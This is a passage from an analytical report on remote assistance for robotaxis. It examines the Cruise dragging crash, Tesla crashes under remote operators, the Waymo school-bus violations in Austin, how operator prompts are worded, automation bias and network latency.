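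The remote staff would have had a much better chance if the car had stayed where it was. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move, since it had just hit something that it was treating as a possible pedestrian. If the interview notes are accurate, the staff had seen a person land on the bonnet and heard the wheels go over something, which was enough to know that the car should not move, even without a camera under the floor. Their poor remote view may well have been good enough to prevent the dragging if the ADS had waited for someone to use it.

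Some evidence against this is that Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor because the remote staff had described it as a "minor collision". The staff may have seen the impact but not grasped how serious it was, which in Endsley's terms would be a failure at the second level. It is also possible that some information was lost as their message was passed on, and the record doesn't show which happened.

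At 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, a Cruise engineer went through the remote centre's data and noticed that the car had stopped almost level with the Nissan and then moved on by one or two car lengths. The picture had also bounced vertically, which a driver would have felt through the seat. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

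An outsider who relied on Cruise's first account would have missed all this. In a declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), a staff member described a call from Cruise the day after the crash. The caller said that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention that it then moved another 20 feet. That account suggests that the human backup worked. An assessor should ask for synchronized records of the car's movements and the operator's video.

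### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Companies must report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026. By July, the published reports included three crashes in which a remote operator had control of the car.

| Date and place | Speed | Object struck | Cause given by Tesla |
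|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | None |
| January 2026, Austin | About 9 mph | Temporary barricade at a construction site | None |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | Tree stump on a grassy slope | Describes the stump as "hidden", but gives no other cause |

In the first crash, the ADS would not move forward from a stop, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. According to Tesla's description, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the operator took over, "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left, then drove up the kerb into a fence.

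The January crash also began with a safety monitor asking for help. According to the full filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the operator took over from a standstill and drove straight ahead until the car scraped its front left wing and tyre. The weather was clear and the recorded time was 03:44, so it was presumably dark. In Houston, the operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road when it went onto the slope. Electrek reports that nobody was hurt there and the damage was minor.

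Without the operator's screen recording and control inputs, it is not possible to tell what caused the three incidents. A flat, compressed picture might hide a kerb, a barricade near the front corner of the car or a stump in grass. But Tesla's descriptions would fit a slow connection, a steering mistake or simple inattention equally well, and the stump might have been invisible to a driver in the car too.

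Companies file these reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, a fact that Electrek emphasizes. Interventions that go well don't appear in the reports. Tesla has not disclosed how many there are, so three crashes could be a terrible record or quite a good one.

Hans and Walter expect a remote driver to deal with construction sites "fairly well and fast" because people can interpret unusual layouts. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving systems. It is plausible that a remote driver would understand the layout, but that doesn't help much if the driver can't tell how close the front wing is to a barricade. In January, a remote operator hit a construction barricade.

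One possible safeguard is what Hans and Walter call shared control, in which the car checks a remote driver's commands and adjusts them or brakes to avoid a collision. This would help with an obstacle that the sensors detect and the operator overlooks, but not with a stump that neither the sensors nor the operator can see.

A search of the coded fields alone would have found only one of the three remote-operation crashes. The January filing lists the driver or operator type as "None", although its narrative describes an operator driving the car. According to Electrek, Houston was the first crash that Tesla coded as remote operation.

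### Finding another view of the street

The simplest addition is a set of cameras for the operator, placed low on the bumpers and perhaps under the floor. They could cover the ground that the main cameras miss, and mud on one lens would not necessarily affect the others. They would still share the car's power and modem, the mobile network, and probably the computer that compresses the video. Spray from one puddle might also cover every lens on one side.

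Adding cameras also leaves less bandwidth for each one. If a car can upload 10 megabits a second, four views get 2.5 megabits each, while nine get 1.1. Cruise's first clip had four views at low resolution, and the sharper nine-view clip took another three minutes to arrive. One solution is to send a few views by default and let the operator call up the rest, but this works only if the operator has a reason to look.

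Showing the operator raw video next to the ADS's labelled scene costs less, because the car already records the video. It can also serve as a check on the software. In the Cruise crash, the woman's legs were in the left camera's picture, but a display of tracked objects would have left her out. However, both displays still depend on the same camera, onboard computer and data link. The labels may also draw the operator's attention away from whatever the ADS has missed, which is part of the wider problem that a car's question can lead the operator to a wrong answer.

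Roadside cameras would be much more independent of the car's sensors and data link. A camera on a traffic-light pole has its own lens and power supply, and if it sends its pictures by cable, it can keep working when the car's modem or the local mobile network fails. Its view from above could show a person lying against the bumper, though not someone completely under the car. Fog, heavy rain and darkness would affect both views, and a city-wide power cut could disable the camera just as many cars need help. Both views would also depend on the company's servers and the operator's workstation. Coverage is probably the greater obstacle, because the company needs the camera owner's permission, a camera at the right spot and software that finds the right feed within seconds.

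A nearby robotaxi from the same fleet could provide another view without any agreement with the city. It sees from a different angle and has its own computer and modem, so a fault in the first car doesn't affect it. But both cars normally have the same type of cameras and run the same software, so a design flaw or a bad update could affect both. They may also depend on the same cell tower. Another car is more likely to be close by in central San Francisco than on a dead-end road in Houston, where Tesla had three active cars according to figures Electrek cites. In a storm or a power cut, the second car may also be waiting for help.

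A passenger in the back seat can feel a wheel go over something, hear a shout from the pavement and look out of a side window, all without the car's cameras. Shi and colleagues list passenger input, alongside the weather, as an outside source of information. If the passenger warns the operator over the car's intercom, the warning still depends on the car's power and modem. A call from the passenger's own phone depends on neither, though it may use the same mast as the car.

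A passenger can also be asleep, drunk, a child or too frightened to explain clearly, and can't see under the car without getting out into traffic. The Cruise robotaxi had no passenger, and everyone who supplied direct information that night was outside it. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the impact, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called. Emergency crews later used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. One of Cruise's contractors on the street found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car, which showed that the car had moved.

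Koopman thinks a safety supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging. That is probably right, since a supervisor could feel the impact and stop the car. But Tesla had a safety monitor in the car during both of its Austin crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in each, while Tesla said only that one was "present" in its January filing. Either way, the monitor had a direct view of the street and did not prevent the remote operator from hitting a fence or a barricade.

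A passenger's warning may go to a customer support agent before it reaches the operator. A company could test this on a closed track by having an employee in the back seat report a hazard that the cameras can't see, and timing how long the car takes to stop.

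## Checking how the car's question shapes the answer

Even with a perfect view of the street, an operator would depend on the ADS to request help and to determine the question. Operators normally look at a car only after the ADS sends a request, so they may never see a mistake that the ADS makes with high confidence. When a request does arrive, its question affects where the operator looks and what the operator can answer.

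Waymo's trouble with school buses involves both problems. An American school bus stops traffic with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped while those signals are on.

### Mistakes that produce no request

The case that first drew federal attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off.

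Waymo later found a software fault behind a series of similar incidents and recalled 3,067 vehicles. It explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December. The ADS has features that keep it from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

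Waymo doesn't mention remote operators in the form, so some of these cars may have sent them requests. But the automated driving system had already recognised the bus and stopped for it before making its error. An operator asked to confirm that this was a school bus would have said yes, and the car might still have driven off.

If a car makes a mistake without asking for help, nothing appears in the operators' queue, so someone else has to notice it. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the reports come mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone has to see the violation as it happens.

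School buses are probably not the only example. In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the ADS may fail to recognise the zone. If that happens, the car can't ask a remote operator about the zone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses in a year and the ADS misjudges 100 of them. In 60 of those cases its confidence is low and it sends the operator a request. In the other 40 it drives past without sending one. Even if the operator answered every request correctly, there would still be 40 illegal passings. An operator who got 5% of the 60 requests wrong would add three more. Halving the operator's error rate would therefore prevent one or two passings a year, while halving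 the ADS's confident errors would prevent 20.

One remedy is to send requests more readily. Waymo told Markey that its ADS already sends requests in some situations where it could confidently proceed. This should catch some confident errors, but only if something else about the scene marks it as ambiguous. A stricter rule would send a request at every stopped school bus, whatever the software's confidence. In the example, operators would then handle 10,000 requests to catch 100 errors, and someone who finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may check less carefully the next time. The rule would also fail whenever the ADS did not recognise the bus.

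### The Austin case of 12 January 2026

The best-documented case of a wrong answer comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. The sequence below follows its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, published on 3 March 2026.

At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. A westbound school bus had stopped in its right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

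The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The ADS sent a request with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

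Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The sixth, the Waymo, was correctly stopped until the remote operator answered its question. The ADS might eventually have driven on without an answer, but on the known facts, the operator's answer led it to pass the bus illegally.

The prompt was poor because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or both, and the ADS couldn't tell which the agent meant. The agent also had to decide whether an extended stop arm counted as "active signals." The prompt left out the decision that mattered, which was whether the car should stay where it was.

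None of this shows why the agent said "No". The agent may have misread the lights, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The picture may also have been poor or out of date. The NTSB has not published the agent's screen recording or the time between question and answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence. Lacking one is an unlikely explanation, because the mistake was made in Michigan and the agents whom Waymo allows to work on foreign licences are in the Philippines.

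The trade magazine School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the evidence. The NTSB called its information preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The incidents continued after January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March, when children were again boarding. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the software fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo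 said the whole fleet had the update.

Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation.

It is not publicly known how many of the other Austin cars sent a request. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the time of each car's request for help, all video of any remote involvement, and the criteria the ADS or the operator used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers do not seem to be public. When Markey asked for a list of incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, Waymo said the information was confidential.

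The missing answers matter because the two failures need different remedies. Better operators would have made little difference if most of the cars never sent a request, but if most sent one and got the wrong answer, the prompt or the training needs fixing.

### What the ADS can reject

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. In the published letters, Nuro says it designed its system to override inputs that could create a safety risk, and May Mobility says its automated driving system can "reject, adjust or delay" a suggested route. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

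The companies' examples are narrower than their claims. Motional's example is an object in the planned path. Waymo writes that its ADS is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it tests this in every software release. That may well be true, but it would not have helped in Austin. The ADS can check a suggested path against the objects its sensors detect. The agent in Michigan instead supplied information about the bus, which the ADS used to plan its own route. If the lane ahead was clear, a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

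The same distinction applies to the red-light case in San Francisco in January 2024, in which a Waymo entered a junction on a remote operator's incorrect command and a moped rider fell. The public record of that case is much less detailed than the NTSB's account of Austin. Without the car's request and the operator's screen, it isn't possible to tell whether the operator overlooked the signal, looked at the wrong one or misunderstood what the car needed. But a red light doesn't block the road, so an ADS that checks only for obstacles can find a clear path through it when there is no cross traffic.

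An ADS could in principle weigh the operator's answer against its own evidence. Let *p* be the probability, on the software's own estimate, that the bus's signals are active, and let *e* be the operator's error rate, which for simplicity is the same for both answers. After the operator answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

*p* × *e* ÷ [*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*)]

If the software's initial estimate of the probability that the signals are on is *p* = 50%, and operators are wrong 2% of the time, the result is 2%. If the initial estimate is 95%, the result is 28%. Suppose the company lets the car move only when the result is below 5%. The car would then follow the operator's answer when the software's initial estimate was below about 72%, and overrule it when the estimate was higher. A real ADS may combine the evidence quite differently, but any sensible method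 will defer to the operator most when the software's own evidence is weakest.

The formula also depends on using the right error rate. Waymo's agents handle easy requests as well as hard ones, so their accuracy could be 98% on average but only 80% on hard-to-read signals. With *p* at 50% and *e* at 20%, the chance that the signals are on after a "No" is one in five. A company that used the average error rate would underestimate this chance and let the car go.

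Better evidence from outside the car would make the veto stronger. Koopman suggests Waymo could have used apps that track school buses online to keep its cars away from them. The same data could be used to check the operator's answer. If the tracker shows a school bus at its stop at 7:55 on a school morning, the ADS has a reason to doubt "No" that doesn't depend on its cameras. The ADS can also keep checking its sensor data after the answer arrives. In Austin, the stop arms were still out as the car went by, although changing the decision halfway past a bus creates a new hazard.

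### How a suggestion affects the person checking it

At Motional and May Mobility, the car may send a proposed plan for the operator to approve. This is faster than having the operator work one out from scratch, but people who check a machine's suggestion tend to favour it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid were more likely than the others to miss events it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The first error resembles that of a remote operator who misses a problem because the car sent no request, and the second resembles that of an operator who approves the car's bad plan despite the evidence on the screen.

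Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

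Neither experiment involved remote operators, who have different training and usually much less time, so the percentages don't apply to them. Automation bias also seems a poor explanation for Austin. The prompt mentioned a school bus with active signals, so an agent who leaned towards the suggestion would have said "Yes". Automation bias should be a bigger concern where the operator sees a path drawn on the screen and only has to click "approve".

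A wrong approval may also affect later trips. Motional told Markey that plans reviewed by its operators can become "high-confidence training data" for the ADS, with the aim of needing less help in future. If an operator approves a bad plan and nobody catches it, the software may learn to make the same mistake without sending a request. Operators would then receive fewer requests, which would look like progress.

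### Comparing question designs

The table compares ways of asking about the Austin bus. Apart from the first prompt, the wordings are invented.

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yes/no | "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | "No" has several meanings |
| Separate yes/no questions | "Is this a school bus?" "Are red lights flashing?" "Is a stop arm out?" | Takes longer, and covers only what the designers thought of |
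| Multiple choice with "can't tell" | "Signals on / signals off / can't tell" | A hurried operator may overuse "can't tell" |
| Approval of a plan | "Pass the bus along this path?" | The operator may lean towards approving |
| Open question | "What is happening ahead?" | Slow, and hard for software to use |

Separate questions look like the best choice for school buses. The ADS can use the answers to identify which part of its classification the operator disputes, and an answer such as "not a school bus, but a stop arm is out" is odd enough to trigger a second look. An open question suits scenes that nobody anticipated, because an operator can mention something no button covers, such as a child running towards the bus. It would probably work better as an optional comment, or as a voice call to a senior colleague, than as the normal way to release a car.

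A "Can't tell" option matters because an operator who has to choose between "Yes" and "No" from a blurred picture will guess, and the ADS will treat the guess as fact. The option is useful only if the car stays stopped when the operator picks it and managers don't count that answer as a failure.

Replayed video is particularly helpful with flashing lights because they are dark part of the time, so a single frame can make an active school bus look inactive. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has worked with the Austin school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, so the lights may have been hard for the ADS to interpret too. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but an agent who thinks the answer is obvious has no reason to. The software could play the last three seconds of video before it accepts an answer, which would delay the answer by three seconds.

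A second agent is a more expensive check, and the two agents can make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 2% of the time and half of those errors come from something they share, such as a blurred lamp or a confusing prompt, both will be wrong about 1% of the time, so adding the second agent only halves the error rate. The second agent would catch more errors if they saw a different camera view, answered a differently worded question and didn't know the first agent's answer.

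Using two agents for every request would be wasteful, because one kind of wrong answer is more dangerous than the other. In Austin, the wrong "No" sent the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" would have left it waiting for a signal that wasn't there. A company could let one agent keep a car stopped but require two to release it.

A stricter option is for the ADS to stay stopped by default. It would wait at a suspected school bus until its own sensors showed the stop arms folded and the lights off, and a single remote answer could not shorten the wait. This matches Texas law, and most school bus stops are short. But if the ADS is wrong about the bus, or the bus has broken down with its arms out, the car will block the road until a crew arrives unless there is another way to release it. Waymo's cars caused disruption at San Francisco's dark traffic lights when many of them waited for permission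 at once. The wait still seems worthwhile for school buses, because the hazard is a child in the road.

The way companies grade operators can undo a good design. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures successfully completed interactions and the time taken to resolve them. Speed is easy to measure on every request, but someone has to review the footage to check whether an answer was correct. Waymo also says it instantly decertifies agents for mistakes and retrains them before they return. That may be reasonable, but the next agent still gets the same prompt. NHTSA's letter to Waymo asked how the company designs and changes the operator's interface, which is at least as useful to know.

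A company can test its prompts without putting a car on the road. Waymo already trains agents with recordings of real events, so it could show different agents the same scenes, vary the wording of the question, and count the wrong answers. To reliably detect a drop from 2% wrong to 1%, it would need about 2,300 answers for each wording, which is not many for a fleet of this size. To test for confident errors, the company would have to use different recordings, in which the car encountered a stopped school bus and the ADS sent no request, and have people who don't know what the car did decide whether it should have moved.

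## Measuring the delay between the street and the operator

A remote operator can answer a question correctly, but the answer may be wrong by the time the car acts on it. The picture on the screen is always slightly old, the operator needs time to think, and the reply takes time to reach the car. A moving car keeps travelling during this delay, and even if the car is stopped, the people around it keep moving.

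### Adding up the delay

*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 170 papers and gives typical times for each step in driving a car remotely.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The camera captures a frame, at 30 frames a second | 17–33 ms |
| Software on the car encodes it | 17–50 ms |
| The frame travels to the operator's workstation | 25–50 ms |
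| The workstation decodes it | 17–32 ms |
| The screen displays it | About 44 ms |
| The operator reacts | 200 ms at the very least, and up to 3 seconds |
| The command travels back | 32 ms |
| The steering or brakes respond | About 50 ms |

Without the operator, the steps add up to between 200 and 290 ms. Company servers on the route can add more. The distance the car covers before it starts to respond is:

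distance = speed × (delay to the operator + reaction time + delay back to the car)

If a remote driver sees the street 300 ms late, takes one second to react, and sends a command that takes 80 ms to reach the car, the total delay is 1.38 seconds. In that time the car travels 6.2 m (20 feet) at 10 mph, or 18.5 m (61 feet) at 30 mph. Braking from 30 mph on a dry road then takes roughly another 13 m.

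Most of that distance comes from the person's reaction time. A driver in the car who also took a second to react would travel 4.5 m at 10 mph and 13.4 m at 30 mph. Working remotely adds 1.7 m at the lower speed, which is more than enough for a front wing to hit a barricade, and 5.1 m at the higher speed.

The mobile network is often a small part of the delay. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, drove a modified Kia Soul over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. A command and its acknowledgement took 47 ms on average. To time the video, the researchers put a running clock in front of the car's camera, placed the operator's screen beside it and filmed both. The video lagged by 202 ms on average and sometimes by more than 300 ms, although the method is accurate only to about 50 ms. The car's steering could take up to 750 ms to follow the operator's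 wheel. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, or about 12 mph.

Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, used a more precise method in a laboratory in Modena. They switched on a light in front of the camera every two seconds and fixed a light sensor to the monitor where the light would appear. Most readings were between 150 and 160 ms, and they added 18–20 ms for 5G. They consider the total good enough for remote driving, though it exceeds the 100–150 ms they give as the usual target.

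The best result comes from a Hungarian trial that Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*. A remote driver controlled a car from about 150 km away. The round-trip transmission time averaged about 30 ms, or about 120 ms with the delays from software and actuators. Krecht and colleagues call this satisfactory for urban speeds. But the trial used a private 5G campus network, which doesn't share its capacity with the public's phones, and the paper gives only averages. It also doesn't break down the 120 ms, so it isn't clear whether the figure includes delays from the camera and the screen. The trial therefore doesn't show that a robotaxi on a public network in a busy city would have delays this short.

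### What the companies told Markey

Senator Markey asked the seven companies for both average and worst-case latency. These are the one-way figures that Markey's office lists in its report:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case, one-way |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, operators in the United States | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | Not listed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
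| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

Tesla's silence about latency matters most, because it is the only one of the seven whose operators drive the cars remotely. Its 10 mph limit helps a good deal, since a car at that speed travels less than half a metre in each tenth of a second of delay. But without a latency figure, an outsider can't work out how far a Tesla travels before it responds to its remote driver.

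The other figures are hard to compare because one company might start timing when light reaches the lens and another when the modem sends the data. In the Luxembourg test, that choice would have changed the measured delay from about 200 ms to about 25 ms. An assessor should ask each company where its timing starts and stops, and whether the figure includes encoding and display.

Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance for its operators in the Philippines, and Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this. Distance certainly accounts for some of the extra 100 ms. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so crossing 11,000 km of Pacific takes at least 55 ms, however good the equipment is. The rest could come from longer cable routes and extra network hops, which Waymo may be able to reduce.

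### Why the slowest moments matter more

Waymo's blog post gives its two figures as medians, so half the messages take longer, but a median doesn't show how much longer. Suppose one link always takes 150 ms, while another takes 150 ms 95% of the time and two seconds the rest. Both have a median of 150 ms, but the second would leave an operator two seconds behind for three minutes of every hour. At 10 mph, a car travels 9 m in two seconds.

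In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) streamed recorded sensor data from a car driving loops around central Minneapolis. When they sent the raw feed from one front camera, the median network delay was 73.5 ms, but 8.7% of frames took more than half a second. Late frames also delayed the ones behind them, so the delay built up.

Compression helped greatly. With the best settings Fezeu and colleagues report for one camera, only about 0.5% of frames missed a target of 100 ms from the car to the decoded picture. Over a drive of seven and a half minutes, or 13,500 frames, that adds up to more than two seconds of video. Late frames would matter little if they were scattered, but two seconds of them in a row could hide a child stepping off the kerb, and they found that bad frames do tend to come together. In one run with three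 cameras, the delay rose from a tenth of a second to four seconds and took more than 30 seconds to recover.

Lidar data was delayed much longer, by a median of two seconds even after the researchers thinned it out. If an operator's screen combined nearly live video with a lidar view that was two seconds old, a moving cyclist could appear in two places. Waymo's 3D drawing of detected objects should need far less data than a raw lidar scan, but an assessor should still check that the drawing and the video show the same moment.

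A varying delay is also harder for a person to handle than a constant one. A remote driver can learn to steer a little early if the picture is always 200 ms behind, but not if the lag keeps changing. Kamtam and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability hurts performance more than the size of the delay does. But variable latency didn't consistently make driving worse in the 2019 simulator study behind the popular 300 ms limit.

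One remedy is to hold early frames back so that the operator sees every frame with the same delay. A company that did this might report a typical delay of 250 ms and still give its operators a more usable picture than a rival whose delay jumps between 100 and 600 ms. The rival would rank first by typical delay, so it would be more useful to ask each company for the delay that 99.9% of frames stay below and for its longest run of late frames.

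### Experiments on remote driving with a delay

Markey's office says a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites the 2019 study, in which Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive several scenarios in a simulator with different delays. Performance had deteriorated once the delay reached about 300 ms. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) write in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* that the decline was gradual and became statistically significant only near that figure. So 300 ms is roughly where the effect became large enough to detect with 28 people, not a boundary between safe and dangerous driving.

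The supposed limit is also a round-trip figure, while the companies gave one-way figures. Motional's 300 ms and 80 ms add up to a round trip of 380 ms. If delays are the same in both directions, Nuro's 200 ms becomes a round trip of 400 ms, and the round trip for Waymo's overseas operators is 500 ms. All three exceed the limit. The companies say they don't drive their cars remotely, but these delays would be alarming if they did.

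Newer experiments suggest that driving starts to get worse at somewhat shorter delays. In 2023, Musicant, Botzer and Shoval tested delays of 50, 150 and 250 ms on simulated intercity roads. Their drivers coped at 150 ms but did significantly worse at 250 ms.

In the 2025 experiment, 29 students drove a simulated urban route with pedestrians, traffic lights, stopped vehicles and gaps in oncoming traffic. Each drove once with a 50 ms delay and twice with a 150 ms delay. Musicant and colleagues found no significant loss of performance and no increase in workload at 150 ms, and concluded that people tolerate delays typical of current networks.

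The crash counts are less reassuring. There were no crashes in the 29 drives at 50 ms and six in the 58 drives at 150 ms. If the delay made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance of all six happening at 150 ms. This is weak evidence that the longer delay causes more crashes, but it also gives little support for calling 150 ms safe. The delay was also constant, so the students never experienced the sudden jumps in delay that Fezeu and colleagues recorded.

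Half of the drives at 150 ms used a predictive display, which draws the car where it should be now instead of where the delayed video shows it. The display didn't help, and three of the six crashes happened with it switched on. It may help at longer delays. Musicant and colleagues cite a small simulator study by Mark Brudnak in which a 500 ms delay cut drivers' speed by 30% and more than doubled their deviation from the path. With a predictive display, drivers regained most of the lost speed and deviated about a third less. But a display that predicts only the car's own movement can't show a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera captured the frame.

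People driving a small mobile robot showed a similar pattern in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025). Their speed and accuracy both first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Slowing down was sensible because it shortens the distance the robot covers during the delay. But beyond about 400 ms, they stopped slowing further, while their accuracy kept falling.

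Delay can also make steering unstable suddenly. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the human operator with a simple lane-keeping program, which would react the same way in every run. The program steered a simulated car at about 19 mph using delayed video from one camera, and they ran each setting 30 times.

| Median one-way video delay | Median one-way command delay | Runs completed |
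|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | About 10 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | About 10 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | About 10 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | About 10 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% |

The program corrected for where the car had been a moment earlier. By the time a correction took effect, the car had often drifted back, so the program overshot and then overcorrected the other way. The exact figures don't carry over to human drivers, who can anticipate a bend and slow down for it much better than this program could. But the results show that an extra 75 ms can be almost harmless at one level of delay and disastrous at another, so a remote driver who copes well with the median delay could be close to losing control without knowing it.

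The experiments suggest that remote driving in a city is fairly manageable with a steady round-trip delay of up to about 150 ms, and doubtful above 250 ms. Nearly all the participants were novices driving in simulators, though. Professional remote drivers may do better, but real streets leave less room for error.

### Advice to a stopped car

None of this applies directly to a stopped car whose operator is deciding which lane some cones have closed. Hans and Walter expect remote assistance to need less bandwidth and tolerate more latency than remote driving, because nobody has to steer in real time. Krecht and colleagues agree, but call the requirements only "slightly looser". Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

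When an operator advises the car, the link is rarely the largest part of the delay. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average. If an answer takes five seconds, the extra 100 ms each way for an agent in the Philippines adds 4%. But in those five seconds, a pedestrian can walk 7 m, about two traffic lanes, and a cyclist at 12 mph can cover 27 m. Waiting for a free agent adds to the total, although an agent who then sees live video at least starts with a current view.

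Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information in the Austin school bus case. Ordinary latency is unlikely to have done so, because the bus's stop arms were out well before the Waymo sent its question, and a picture a quarter of a second old would still have shown them. Only a frozen feed or a much older clip could have left them out.

How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on what it is about. The time limits in this table are only illustrations.

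| Answer | What could change | Reasonable limit | What the ADS should check before moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cones close the left lane" | A worker moves the cones | A minute or two | Whether the cones are where they were |
| "That object is a plastic bag" | The bag blows away and something else takes its place | Several seconds | Whether it is still the same object |
| "The officer is waving you on" | The officer turns to stop traffic | One or two seconds | Whether the officer's posture has changed |
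| "The junction is clear" | A cyclist arrives | Under a second | Everything, so the operator's answer adds little |

To enforce a limit on delay, the car must measure how old the operator's response is. In Khalil and Kwon's test system, for example, the car's software embeds the time in a small patch of pixels in every video frame, and the remote side timestamps each command it sends. The controller can also detect stale video and brake if it keeps failing to detect the lane.

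Comparing time stamps from two computers works only if their clocks agree. For advice, it is simpler for the operator's workstation to return the car's own time stamp with the answer, so the car can subtract it from the current time on the same clock. If the answer is too old, the ADS discards it, keeps the car where it is and sends a new request.

The measured age of an operator's answer depends heavily on which video frame's timestamp the workstation returns with it. Suppose that video takes 300 ms to reach the operator, who studies the scene for four seconds and clicks, and that the click takes 80 ms to reach the car. The answer's measured age on arrival is 4.38 seconds if the workstation returns the timestamp of the first frame the operator saw, but 0.38 seconds if it returns that of the frame on the screen at the moment of the click.

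The second figure is too low because people don't react instantly to what they see. If reacting takes a second, an operator who kept watching has answered about the street as it was 1.38 seconds ago. One who was looking at another monitor or rewinding the video may have answered about an even older scene. A cautious company would add at least a second when calculating the age of every answer, and would switch the screen back to live video before letting the operator click.

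A limit can also be too short. If operators need three or four seconds to respond and the car measures an answer's age from the first frame, a two-second limit would reject almost every answer. The car would then keep repeating the same request, wasting the operators' time while it blocked the road.

The ADS must check before moving, even when the operator's answer is recent. As the school bus case showed, this check is least reliable for whatever the ADS couldn't judge for itself, so answers about those things need the strictest time limit.

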